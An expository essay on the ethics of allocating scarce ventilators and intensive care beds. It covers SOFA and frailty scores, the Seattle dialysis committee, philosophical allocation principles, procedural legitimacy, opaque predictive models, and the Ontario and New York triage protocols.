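# Algorithms and the fair allocation of ventilators and intensive care beds

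## Scarce beds and ventilators, and who should decide

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when staff cannot treat all of them at once, or at all. Emergency departments do it every day, and low-priority patients there usually just wait longer, but in intensive care a low priority can mean death. Since the 2000s, health authorities and hospitals have therefore written triage protocols, which set out who gets a scarce treatment and in what order. In the United States, these protocols are part of crisis standards of care, the rules that replace normal standards when a disaster exhausts resources. Many protocols rank patients by a numerical score. Software could calculate this score, or a model trained on patient records could replace it.

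### How beds run out

A mechanical ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who can no longer breathe well enough alone. *Intensive care*, an expert report by Summers and Suntharalingam (2024) for the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes how staff sedate the patient, pass a tube through the vocal cords and connect the machine, which early in a severe illness does almost all the work of breathing. As the patient improves, staff lower the pressure and the sedation until the patient can breathe unaided. The ventilator keeps the patient alive but does not cure the illness, so a bed may stay occupied for many days.

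A hospital can borrow ventilators faster than it can train people to run them. British standards call for one trained nurse for each ventilated patient, so a unit that grows from 10 such patients to 30 needs 20 more intensive care nurses on every shift. In 2020 hospitals met the surge by spreading their specialists over more beds and bringing in staff from other departments, which Summers and Suntharalingam say diluted care for everyone on the unit. Boreskie, Boreskie and Melady (2020), in *Age is just a number*, warned that Canada could, in the worst case, be short thousands of intensive care beds if its admission rates matched those in China and Italy.

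Whether there is a shortage depends partly on how officials count beds. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland compared their patient numbers with the number of beds they had before the pandemic, which put occupancy above 100%. England often used a theoretical expanded maximum instead, and many people concluded that beds had stood empty throughout. One hospital can also be full while another has room, so a British plan from 2020 required hospitals to transfer patients until every unit within reach was full before they started ranking them.

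### Ranking, refusal and reallocation

If two patients need the last bed, the one ranked higher gets it, and the other keeps a claim on the next one. A doctor may also refuse a patient while beds are empty, to keep those beds for people more likely to benefit. Reallocation goes further, because staff take a ventilator or bed from a patient who is using it and give it to another. In practice, ranking, refusal and reallocation can overlap. For example, if no bed comes free in time, a low rank has the same result as a refusal.

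All of these differ from the ordinary decision that intensive care would not help. Specialists make that decision many times a day, even when beds are free, because the treatment is harsh and may only prolong dying. *Frailty Triage*, an article on the ethics of rationing by frailty, argues that treatment for a very frail patient might not be strictly futile, but that doctors might still be justified in withholding it as a poor use of limited resources. That justification applies only during a shortage.

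The British plan kept to first come, first served. In March 2020 the UK's health department asked three experts, including Suntharalingam, how to choose between patients if intensive care filled up nationally. Their brief excluded refusal in advance and removal from a ventilator, on the grounds that these were too complex to settle in the time available and needed far more public consultation. The department dropped the project after a week, when it no longer expected to run out of beds.

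### The Seattle committee

Modern debate about such choices usually goes back to kidney dialysis. Early machines used up an artery and a vein at each session, so doctors could offer a patient only a few sessions. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, recounts how Belding Scribner, a physician in Seattle, devised a permanent shunt that allowed repeated treatment, which could keep patients alive indefinitely. His centre had 17 places and far more candidates. Doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and from 1962 a committee of mostly lay people, including a minister, a lawyer, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader, chose among the rest.

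The members considered age, sex, marital status, dependents, occupation, education, income and net worth, past performance and "future potential". Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, writes that they had agreed to use social worth, the patient's expected contribution to society, as their main criterion. Aulisio instead describes the phrase as a criticism that others applied to their list. According to Governing, a magazine on American state and local government, the committee chose 10 of its first 17 patients, and the other seven died. According to an estimate in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, the committee accepted about 60 of 80 medically suitable candidates from 1962 to 1967.

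Press coverage set off a public outcry, and the group became known as the "God Committee". In 1972 Congress removed the need to choose among patients by extending federal funding for dialysis to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Ross puts the annual cost at $280 million for 10,000 patients at the start and $39.5 billion for 382,000 patients in 2008. No legislature can hire several thousand intensive care nurses in the week that a pandemic peaks, so the question of how to select patients for ventilators remained unresolved.

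People have drawn two lessons from Seattle. One is that nobody should judge a stranger's worth, and that a standard measure would be fairer. Ross argues in this way for rationing dialysis by expected years of life adjusted for their quality, while conceding that putting a cost on life is a value judgment. The other lesson comes from Scribner himself, who, Aulisio reports, recognised that once doctors had applied a few obvious medical exclusions, the question of whom to treat had no strictly medical or scientific answer. If he was right, using a standard measure still means choosing by somebody's values, but the choice is made earlier, when the measure is set.

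### Four kinds of decider

Doctors at the bedside have made these decisions the longest. In *Frailty and the value of a human in Covid times*, Goodwin, Shelton and Weiner describe a case that Shelton observed before the pandemic. A 76-year-old man with a broken hip, heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease would probably die without an operation and might well die from one. The anaesthetist stepped back and remarked that the man did not pass "the end of the bed test". He and an intensive care consultant looked at the notes and a blood test, agreed that the patient was too frail, and did not operate. The patient died two days later. The doctors used no score, so everything was left to their judgment, including which facts mattered. Goodwin and colleagues think the informal phrase reflects long experience, and they may well be right, but a relative would have found it hard to check the decision.

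A committee shares that judgment among several people, who have to give one another reasons. The members of the Seattle committee still had to decide both the criteria and each case. Committees are also slow when a patient needs a ventilator within hours, unless they only apply an existing rule.

Experts make most of the judgments in a fixed points table before it is used, when they decide what earns points. The most important such table here is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which European intensive care specialists drew up in 1994 and published in 1996. Clinicians score each of six organ systems from 0 for normal function to 4 for severe failure, then add the scores for a total between 0 and 24. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) reprints the original cut-offs, which the table below applies to an invented patient.

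| Organ system | Measurement | 0 points | 4 points | Invented patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | above 400 | 100 or less, with breathing support | 180, on a ventilator | 3 |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per mm³) | above 150 | 20 or less | 120 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | above 12 | 0.9 | 0 |
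| Circulation | Blood pressure, and the drugs that support it | normal pressure, no drugs | high doses, e.g. norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min | norepinephrine at 0.08 | 3 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | below 6 | 15, assumed | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | above 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 9 |

That score of 9 depends on several choices. Three points for the lungs count the same as three for the circulation. Because the patient is sedated, the doctor has to guess how alert he would otherwise be. If nobody had measured his bilirubin, the convention would have been to assume a normal value and give him 0 points for it. The cut-offs are also choices. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised them, and under the new version this patient's lungs and circulation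 would get 2 points each instead of 3. Among 289,000 patients in an American database, the revision lowered the total for 40%, raised it for 11% and left it the same for the rest, with no change in the patients' condition.

Moreno and colleagues stress that the table's makers wanted to describe how organs fail from day to day and supplied no equation for predicting death. Doctors outside the UK later proposed it for triage because it gave them a ready number for severity. Summers and Suntharalingam point out that even if a score correctly predicts that 80% of a group of patients will die, doctors cannot use it to identify the 20% who will live.

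The Clinical Frailty Scale also produces a number. Canadian researchers introduced it in 2005 to summarize an older person's examination. According to *To Be Frail or Not to Be Frail*, a review of research on frailty, it began with seven levels and later grew to nine. Level 1 is very fit and level 9 is terminally ill. A hypothetical woman of 80 might wash and dress herself but rely on her daughter to do her banking and drive her to the shops. By the descriptions that *Caring for the critically ill patients over 80* reproduces, she is at level 5, mildly frail. If she also needs help with bathing and keeping house, she is at level 6. The description of level 7 covers people who depend on others for all personal care but seem stable and not at high risk of dying within about six months.

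Dalhousie University's *Using the Clinical Frailty Scale to Rapidly Assay Grades of Fitness* (2020), the official guidance, describes the scale as a "judgement-based tool" and not a questionnaire. The score is therefore a doctor's impression recorded in a standard form, and two doctors may disagree about how much assistance counts as help. Doctors also have to rate the patient as she was two weeks before admission. Summers and Suntharalingam say that referring teams often miss this point. They also warn that nobody has validated the scale for people under 65, and that it can overstate the danger for someone with a stable condition such as cerebral palsy, who may need daily help but have healthy organs.

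The fourth decider is a model learned from data. A statistical procedure, rather than a panel, sets the weight of each measurement by finding what best predicted some outcome in past patients. The ISARIC-4C score, which researchers built quickly from the records of people in UK hospitals with Covid-19, is close to this. Summers and Suntharalingam consider it the most accurate predictor for such patients, though it arrived too late for the first wave and they would still let clinical judgment override it. People still choose which records to use, which measurements to include, which outcome to predict, and how a given probability should affect a patient's place in the queue. Ranzani and colleagues tested their revised cut-offs against deaths in intensive care because all their registries recorded those. That is a sensible reason, but a model fitted to the same outcome would not count a death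 a month after the patient left the unit.

The last two deciders overlap. The SOFA revision began with votes by 60 experts, and the researchers then checked the proposed thresholds against about 2.1 million admissions, using an algorithm that finds cut-offs in data. Where the votes and the data disagreed, a committee decided under a rule that put clinical meaning ahead of predictive power. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, expect hospital software to calculate the new score in real time and feed it to AI systems that support decisions. A user can also ask a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to choose between patients. But its developers need not have chosen any triage outcome, so it may be hard to find out what its ranking is based on.

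### Impartial, neutral, legitimate

A rule is impartial if it treats patients the same when they are alike in the respects it counts. It is value-neutral only if it takes no side on which respects should count. The Seattle committee shows how much the two can differ. Nancy Spaeth, a patient the committee accepted, recalled in University of Washington Magazine that its members saw the files with the names blacked out. That is a serious safeguard against favouritism, but the files still included income and occupation.

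Newer proposals have better lists of what triage should ignore, but they still depend on a judgment about who should come first. *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic* rules out ethnicity, sex, purchasing power, social status, intellectual disability and specific illnesses as grounds for triage, then ranks patients on the Clinical Frailty Scale. A banker and a cleaner at level 4 get the same priority, which is impartial. But the proposal also says the scale measures cognitive as well as physical frailty and reflects a patient's other illnesses, so some of the excluded factors may still affect the score. Ranking by frailty also assumes that the patient more likely to survive should come before the one who has waited longest or the one who has had the fewest years of life. A lottery would rest on a value judgment too, namely that none of these differences should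 matter.

Legitimacy can similarly be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy concerns whether a decision-maker has the right to decide and gives those affected good reason to accept the result. Perceived legitimacy concerns whether people regard the decision-maker and the decision as rightful. If a health ministry with clear legal authority publishes a ranking rule, explains it and hears appeals, it has a fair claim to normative legitimacy. But it lacks perceived legitimacy if the relatives of patients near the bottom regard the rule as a way to be rid of the old. Conversely, a hospital might win trust with a formula that nobody had authorised, because it looked scientific. Goodwin and colleagues report that in England, newspaper accusations that hospitals had rationed care by frailty persisted although the health service replied that intensive care beds had never run short. Surveys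 can measure that kind of distrust but cannot establish whether it is deserved.

Two claims about impersonal allocation are in dispute. The first is that people would accept it as fairer than a choice by doctors or a committee, because favouritism, charm and bribes cannot influence a rule. This would be false if people wanted a human being to decide, or accepted a rule only when it favoured the patients they would have chosen anyway. The second claim is that a score seems neutral but conceals disputed value judgments. Since every ranking contains values, supporting this claim requires showing that reasonable people disagree about the values in the score and that the numbers make those values hard to see. A table published with its reasons might contain many value judgments and conceal none. Both claims could be true, in which case some of the public's acceptance would depend on people not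 knowing what the score counts.

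## Philosophical arguments about impartial and legitimate allocation

Scribner doubted that medicine alone could choose among his dialysis patients, and philosophers have made the same point about scarce treatment in general. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009) that there are "no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Any ranking of patients therefore needs a moral principle, and people hold conflicting ones.

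### The rival principles

Persad and colleagues assess eight allocation principles in four pairs. A lottery and first come, first served both aim to treat people equally. Sickest first and youngest first both favour the worst-off, defined respectively as people with the worst prospects now and people who have had the fewest years of life. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years both maximise benefit. The last two principles consider usefulness. A hospital might favour people whose work will save others, such as vaccine makers, or reward people who have made sacrifices, such as organ donors.

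Persad and colleagues think that no principle is enough by itself, but they object to some more than others. They consider a lottery incomplete because it ignores whether a patient stands to gain 40 years or four months, which a hospital can correct by combining it with other principles. First come, first served lets irrelevant factors affect who is treated, because well-off people hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or child care. This criticism also applies to the British plan of 2020, though perhaps less strongly, since a patient whose lungs fail suddenly has little chance to get ahead in a queue. Persad and colleagues also reject treating the sickest first, arguing that when a shortage lasts, how ill someone is today is arbitrary, and a patient who looks healthier now may be worse off later.

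Persad and colleagues propose the complete lives system, which combines youngest first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries. In a public health emergency, it also gives priority to people whose work saves others. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, while small children and old people get less. Adolescents come before infants because they have formed plans for their lives and have received years of care and schooling that an early death would waste. Persad and colleagues deny that this is ageism, arguing that everyone who is now 65 was once 25.

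Critics reply that the system discriminates unfairly against children and gives little practical guidance in central cases. The second complaint matters more for triage. Persad and colleagues call their system a framework, "not an algorithm", and do not say how many extra years for one person would outweigh another person's life. A hospital that wanted to rank patients would have to decide that itself.

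### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Patient A is 45 and has a 0.9 chance of surviving with the ventilator and a 0.7 chance without it. Patient B is 75 and has a 0.6 chance with it and a 0.1 chance without it. If they survive, A can expect to live 40 more years and B 10. Suppose also that these figures are correct.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who comes first |
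|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of survival on the ventilator | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Most expected survivors (gain in chance of survival) | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | B |
| Most expected life-years gained | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | A |
| Sickest first (chance of death without the ventilator) | 0.3 | 0.9 | B |
| Youngest first (age) | 45 | 75 | A |
| Lottery (chance of the ventilator) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither |

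The first two rules disagree because A will probably live even without the ventilator. If the hospital gives it to A, it can expect 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 survivors. If it gives it to B, it can expect 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Over 100 such pairs, a hospital that always chose the patient with the better chance on the ventilator would lose 30 more people than one that chose the patient with more to gain. An official who promises to put the patients most likely to survive first may not realise that more people can die as a result. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, follow British transplant guidelines in calling survival with treatment "utility" and the difference that treatment makes "benefit".

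Counting years puts A ahead again, and B would need to expect more than 16 further years to rank above him. Some health economists also adjust each year for its quality. On a British scale that Persad and colleagues describe, a year with moderately impaired mobility counts as 0.85 of a year in perfect health. If A had such an impairment, his gain would fall from 8 years to 6.8. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else.

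A coin toss would give A and B equal chances of getting the ventilator, but A's overall chance of survival would be 0.8 and B's would be 0.35. No way of allocating a single ventilator can make their chances of survival equal, because A has a 0.7 chance without it and B has only a 0.6 chance with it. Giving it to B would bring their chances closest. People who agree that patients should have equal chances therefore still have to decide whether that means equal chances of getting the ventilator or of surviving.

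All these answers use the same facts about the patients, so people who defend different rules are not disagreeing about prognosis. Better prediction would still help if doctors could foresee exactly what would happen to each patient with and without the ventilator. Assuming that the ventilator never kills anyone and that the two patients' outcomes are independent, A would need it to survive in 20% of cases and B in 50%. In half of such pairs, exactly one patient would need it to live, and the choice would be easy. In another 40%, it would make no difference to either.

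In the remaining 10% of cases, both patients would live with the ventilator and die without it. Either choice would save one life, counting years of life would favour A, and a lottery would still give each patient an even chance. So even with perfect foresight, people would sometimes have to choose between the rules, and they would have to do so more often in a real surge, when many patients need each free machine.

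More accurate prediction can also start new disputes. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues compare two liver patients, each with twice the average risk of rejecting a transplant in the first year. One has an unfavourable immune system, and the other will probably not take his medication. A model might predict both risks equally well, but people would still have to decide whether the second patient should lose priority for something he has not yet done. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues find it hard to justify holding him responsible in advance, but they defend using the prediction because it would get more benefit from scarce organs.

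### Should the numbers decide?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that there is any general duty to save the most lives, a principle that may seem the least controversial of these. He imagines a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. If David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that a friend who owned it could give it to David, since a friend may care about David's life as David does. He reasons that if affection for David is enough to excuse someone from saving the five, the duty to save them cannot have been strong.

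Taurek's deeper reason is that each of the five would lose his own life, and nobody would suffer five times what David would suffer. He says that if he had no tie to any of the six, he might toss a coin, which would give each of them an even chance.

A public hospital is in a different position from a private owner, as another of Taurek's examples shows. A coastguard captain can sail first to a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or to a few people in the south. The ship belongs to all the islanders, who could have agreed in advance to save the larger group, because none of them knew where they would be and the policy gave everyone the best chance of rescue. The number of people in each group would then matter because the islanders had accepted that rule, even if many deaths are no worse than a few.

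Taurek adds that this justification fails if people already know which end of the island they live on. The few in the south would be agreeing to be left behind. This is a serious problem for triage. A healthy man of 30 does not know whether he will one day be in A's position or B's, so he has reason to accept the rule that saves the most people. But a woman with severe lung disease has much less reason to accept it, because she has a good idea of where a survival ranking would put her.

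Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains the underlying theory, in which a claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person, and fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients had equal claims to one ventilator, perfect fairness would mean giving it to neither, but no sensible doctor would do that. A lottery is second best because it gives the patients equal chances, though not equal outcomes.

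Broome suggests a weighted lottery when claims are unequal. The weights for patients A and B depend on what they have a claim to. If it is a better chance of survival, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.5, and B should have about a 71% chance of winning. If it is further years of life, the ratio is 8 to 5, and A should have about a 62% chance. Broome does not mean the proportions to be exact, but here the choice of claim changes which patient is more likely to win.

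The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. In a passage that Piller quotes, he imagines one person who needs a medicine to save his life and another who needs it to save his little finger, and asks why anyone should risk even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the medicine goes to the second person. Piller answers that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery when claims are so unequal.

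Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, would give lotteries a much smaller role. He argues that claims are rarely equal and that doctors usually have time to find out whose is stronger. A weighted lottery would not save this effort, since someone must measure the claims before setting the odds. Some protocols use lotteries only to break ties, but Fumagalli questions whether a lottery is the only justified method even then. His argument is convincing when one claim is plainly stronger. But he deliberately leaves open what makes a claim strong, which is what people would dispute about A and B.

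### What people regard as a fair procedure

People who cannot agree on a principle might still agree on a way of choosing one. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people see such procedures as legitimate, while philosophers have mostly studied whether the procedures are justified.

Some of the psychological work began with legal disputes. According to *Organizational Justice*, an overview of research on fairness, Thibaut and Walker argued in 1975 that disputants consider a procedure fair when they have "process control", meaning they can voice their concerns to try to influence the decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler later studied how people judged their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that they valued being heard and treated with respect, as well as getting the result they wanted. They valued a chance to speak even when they thought it had little influence, as long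 as they believed the official had considered what they said.

Gerald Leventhal's 1980 work applies more directly to triage because he wrote about allocating resources. In his view, people regard a procedure as fair if it is consistent, free from bias, accurate, correctable, representative of those affected, and ethical. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, describe freedom from bias as the absence of self-interest. The table below applies Leventhal's criteria to a points-based score such as SOFA and to an opaque model, one whose users cannot tell how it arrives at an estimate.

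| Criterion | Points table | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Equal measurements earn equal points, though doctors may differ where they have to guess | Equal inputs normally get equal estimates until the developers update the model |
| Freedom from bias | Staff cannot favour a friend without falsifying an entry | The same holds for staff, but the developer may have a commercial interest |
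| Accuracy | The table uses only a few measurements | The model can use many more and may predict better |
| Correctability | A relative can find a wrong entry and redo the sum | Staff can correct an entry and run the model again, but cannot follow the calculation |
| Representativeness | Depends on who sat on the panel that set the points | Depends on who chose the outcome to predict and whose records the developers used |
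| Ethicality | Anyone can see which factors earn points | Clinical data may stand in for factors that the developers meant to leave out |

Neither device gives a patient a say in the decision at the bedside. A doctor can change her decision after listening to B's daughter, but staff who apply a fixed ranking can't act on what the daughter tells them. A hospital could consult patients' groups when it sets the rule, but they would speak for patients in general rather than for B. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015) separates respect and candour from procedural rules such as consistency. A family might therefore accept that the ranking was consistent and still feel wronged by how staff told them about it.

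### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential account of legitimate rationing, called accountability for reasonableness, for health systems that must set limits although people disagree about values. Badano (2018) explains that Daniels drew on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is just because a fair procedure led to it. Under accountability for reasonableness, the procedure must meet four conditions.

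Relevance requires decision-makers to rely on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. *SARS and hospital priority setting*, a case study of one hospital, describes such people as seeking terms they can justify to each other, which narrows disagreement without removing it. A points table meets this condition fairly well. B's family can see that failing kidneys add as many points as failing lungs, and can ask why. If the hospital uses an opaque model, it can defend the aim of predicting survival, but it may be unable to tell the family whether B's estimate depends on her lungs or on something that reflects where she lives.

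Under the publicity condition, a hospital must make both its decisions and its reasons accessible. Printing the SOFA table on one page would meet only half of this condition, because the cut-offs do not explain why severity should determine rank. If the hospital published a neural network's parameters, readers would learn almost nothing from them. They would learn more if it stated what the model predicts, whose records the developers used, how often the model is wrong, and how staff use its predictions to set each patient's priority.

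Patients also need a way to appeal. *Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia National Health Insurance*, a study of rationing in hospitals, lists among the requirements an opportunity to revise decisions in light of further evidence or arguments. A relative might challenge a sedated patient's SOFA score by disputing the doctor's guess at the patient's alertness, which can account for up to four points. With an opaque model, relatives can dispute the facts that staff entered but not how much each fact counted, because nobody can tell them. Whether the hospital uses a score or a model, B may die within hours, so a slow appeal could change the rule only for later patients.

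The fourth condition, enforcement, requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the other three are met. An auditor could recalculate a points total from a patient's notes years later. To check a model, the auditor would need the version used at the time, the data that staff entered, and permission from the software's owner. With these, the auditor could test the model more thoroughly than anyone can test a doctor, by changing one entry at a time for thousands of invented patients.

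A hospital could meet all four conditions and still give the ventilator to either patient. Fair-minded people might decide to save the most lives, which favours B, or the most life-years, which favours A. Critics have complained that Daniels never explained in what sense the resulting decisions are fair. Persad and colleagues hold that a fair procedure is necessary for legitimacy but cannot ensure a just result. The problem is most serious when few of the people ranked last by a rule helped choose it.

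### For and against impersonal rules

Without a rule, one doctor might give a ventilator to patient A and another might give it to patient B, even though the patients are the same. A rule prevents this and also protects patients who have no friends on the hospital staff. Even Taurek, who would let the private owner of a drug use it to save someone he likes, accepts that a coastguard captain cannot justify his choice of whom to rescue from an island by personal preference, because everyone there has an equal claim on the ship.

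But staff can also manipulate the information a rule uses. Persad and colleagues report that some American transplant centres temporarily altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to get organs under a sickest-first policy. They see an advantage in their own system's use of age, which identity documents show quickly and accurately. By the same reasoning, a frailty rating is a weak safeguard against manipulation, because it records a doctor's impression.

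A rule may also spare doctors the burden of deciding who lives. Fumagalli is not persuaded by this argument as made for lotteries, because those who decide to use a lottery are responsible for that decision, and their choice still makes the difference between life and death. His reply is strongest against the officials who choose the procedure. A junior doctor who applies a ministry's rule did not choose it, and may well find applying it easier to bear than choosing freely between two patients. The rule transfers much of the responsibility to the ministry, whose decisions may be easier for the public to question.

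In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts turn to strict quantification mainly when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgment. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed detailed cost-benefit analysis as powerful opponents challenged its water projects. On this view, numbers let officials make decisions without appearing to make them, and a hospital might adopt a score because it would be easy to defend in court, whether or not it ranked the right patients first. Porter's theory explains why people adopt numbers, however, and a hospital that adopts a score to protect itself may still treat patients more evenly than it did before.

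In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separate two decisions: how much of a scarce good a society will provide, and who will get it. A debate about which of two patients should get the last ventilator can distract people from the earlier decision to train so few intensive care nurses. Calabresi and Bobbitt also argue that societies move between methods of allocation, such as markets, lotteries, political bodies and juries that give no reasons, because each method eventually and visibly violates some value that people want to uphold. If they are right, the public might accept an algorithm at first but reject it after seeing whom it ranked last.

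Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) introduced the term "agency laundering" for a related fault. People launder their agency when they give a task to a technology and let its involvement obscure their own responsibility for the result. Suppose a hospital director adopts a model that ranks patients by their chance of survival on a ventilator. A patient is denied a ventilator and dies, and the director tells her family that the algorithm made the decision. But he chose the model, and he could have chosen one that ranked patients by how much they would benefit from a ventilator. He would not be laundering his agency if he said that the hospital had chosen the rule, gave its reasons and took responsibility for it. A doctor can do the same as the director with a printed protocol, so the objection is to how people use a rule, not to algorithms as such.

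### Does fairness require an explanation?

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that anyone who allocates scarce treatment should be able to explain how the algorithm reached its result. Their main example is liver transplantation, where researchers have trained neural networks to predict how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient. These networks predict better than simpler formulas but do not show how much each piece of information counted. Even if developers leave out a patient's occupation, ethnicity and place of residence, a combination of clinical measurements may carry the same information, and nobody could tell how much it had affected the ranking. Rueda and colleagues conclude that opacity makes it harder to detect bias and to hold anyone responsible, and that both matter most when refusing treatment may kill the patient.

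They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first. London points out that doctors often use treatments, such as aspirin and lithium, without knowing why they work, and argues that testing whether a treatment works is more important than explaining it. His reasoning implies that if an opaque model is better at finding the patients a ventilator would save, people will die if a hospital rejects it for lack of an explanation. Doctors' judgments can be opaque too, as with the anaesthetist's "end of the bed test".

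The comparison with lithium is weaker than it looks, because a patient takes lithium for her own benefit and can usually refuse it, whereas B would go without a ventilator for somebody else's benefit. A doctor can also say what lithium is for, even if he cannot say how it works. The comparison with doctors is stronger, because although a doctor can answer questions, the reasons he gives may not be the ones he acted on, and nobody can run his decision again with one fact changed. Anyone who rejects an opaque model therefore has to show that the doctor or points table that would replace it is fairer in practice.

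Rueda and colleagues do not propose banning opaque models. They think an opaque ordering does less harm when every patient will eventually get a bed than when some will get none. They want humans to make the final decision and hospitals to explain why they adopted a model and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. They also accept that not using an accurate model has drawbacks, and they cite research in which people who had to choose between accuracy and explanation preferred accuracy for allocating scarce treatments. They do not think the two must conflict, since some medical systems already do well on both.

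B's family might ask why her chance of survival is 0.6 and why that puts her behind A. If the model is opaque, the hospital can't answer the first question. It can always answer the second, because people chose the ranking rule. Most of the disputed values are in that rule, so a hospital that kept it secret would conceal more, even with a fully explainable model, than one that published the rule but used an opaque model.

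On Broome's approach, one would weigh the remaining loss of fairness against the lives at stake. If an opaque model would save 65 of every 100 patients and a points table 60, the case for the model would be strong. If the figures were 60.2 and 60, few people would give up the ability to check the ranking for so small a gain. The actual figures have to come from patient records rather than philosophical argument.

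## What ventilator and intensive care protocols say

A hospital that ranks patients has to decide how much a short life expectancy should count against them, a question philosophers can leave open. Four protocols differ on this. Clinicians in Ontario published the earliest in 2006, to prepare for an influenza pandemic. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015), whose members included doctors, lawyers, clergy and philosophers, also wrote its guidelines for an influenza pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) is a model policy that hospitals can adapt. The *COVID-19 Decision Support Tool* is a one-page British draft from March 2020 that the government never issued.

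Such protocols were common in the United States by the first wave of Covid-19. Piscitello (2020) counted 26 states with public ventilator guidelines on 10 May 2020. Fifteen used the SOFA score for the initial ranking of adults, 11 recommended excluding some patients, and six considered limited life expectancy. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted or were adopting the Pittsburgh framework, according to Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an article from Pittsburgh's own medical centre.

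### Ontario and New York

The Ontario drafters worked from a forecast that influenza patients alone would need 171% of the province's intensive care beds at the peak. They found no existing triage protocol for intensive care, so they built one around the SOFA score, which requires only simple laboratory tests. A doctor first checks whether the patient needs intensive care because of failing lungs or dangerously low blood pressure that a ward cannot treat. The doctor then goes through a list of exclusions, and a patient who meets any of them does not get an intensive care bed, whatever the SOFA score.

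The list covers people over 85 and people with severe cognitive impairment, metastatic cancer, advanced neuromuscular disease, severe injuries, some kinds of cardiac arrest, or end-stage disease of the heart, lungs or liver. The drafters included some of these patients because they would probably die even in intensive care, others because they might live but would need more care than a hospital could justify in a pandemic, and others because they had an underlying illness that typically kills more than half of patients within one or two years. The first reason concerns whether the treatment works, the second how much of a scarce resource one person may use, and the third how long a survivor must live to justify using the bed.

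The drafters left age out of the first version of the protocol because they doubted that it was a strong predictor of outcomes in intensive care generally. They added an age limit because experts and other stakeholders consistently asked for one, but noted that the question needed more research and public input. In the protocol, "Age > 85 yr" appears on the same list as measurements of lung function, with no indication that it was added after consultation.

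Patients who meet none of the exclusion criteria get a colour. A SOFA score of 7 or less, or the failure of a single organ, makes a patient red, the highest priority. Patients who score 8 to 11 are yellow and get beds that no red patient needs. Those above 11 are blue, and staff treat them outside intensive care, as they do excluded patients. Green patients have no significant organ failure and can wait. The published article is inconsistent about a score of exactly 11, which is yellow in the chart but too high for continued treatment in the text. A doctor's guess at a sedated patient's alertness can change the score by more than one point, which can affect the patient's priority. The article gives no rule for choosing between two patients of the same colour.

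New York's guidelines use the same four colours but have much narrower exclusions. Doctors exclude only patients whose condition would cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. The Task Force rejected old age as a criterion because it discriminates, and because age already affects any measure of general health. It also rejected lotteries, priority for health workers, and first come, first served as the main method. Instead, it chose the chance of survival, which triage officers estimate for adults largely from the SOFA score. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed*, a simulation study, describes this strategy as unvalidated.

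The Task Force defines red patients as those likely to recover with a ventilator and unlikely to recover without one. This definition depends on how much a ventilator would help, but the SOFA score measures only how ill a patient is. A ventilator may help two patients with the same score by very different amounts.

If several red patients have about the same chance of survival, the hospital draws lots each time a ventilator comes free. The one exception is that a child may go before adults, which the Task Force attributes to a "strong societal preference for saving children". A 17-year-old can therefore take precedence over an 18-year-old, but patients aged 18 and 80 have equal chances in the lottery.

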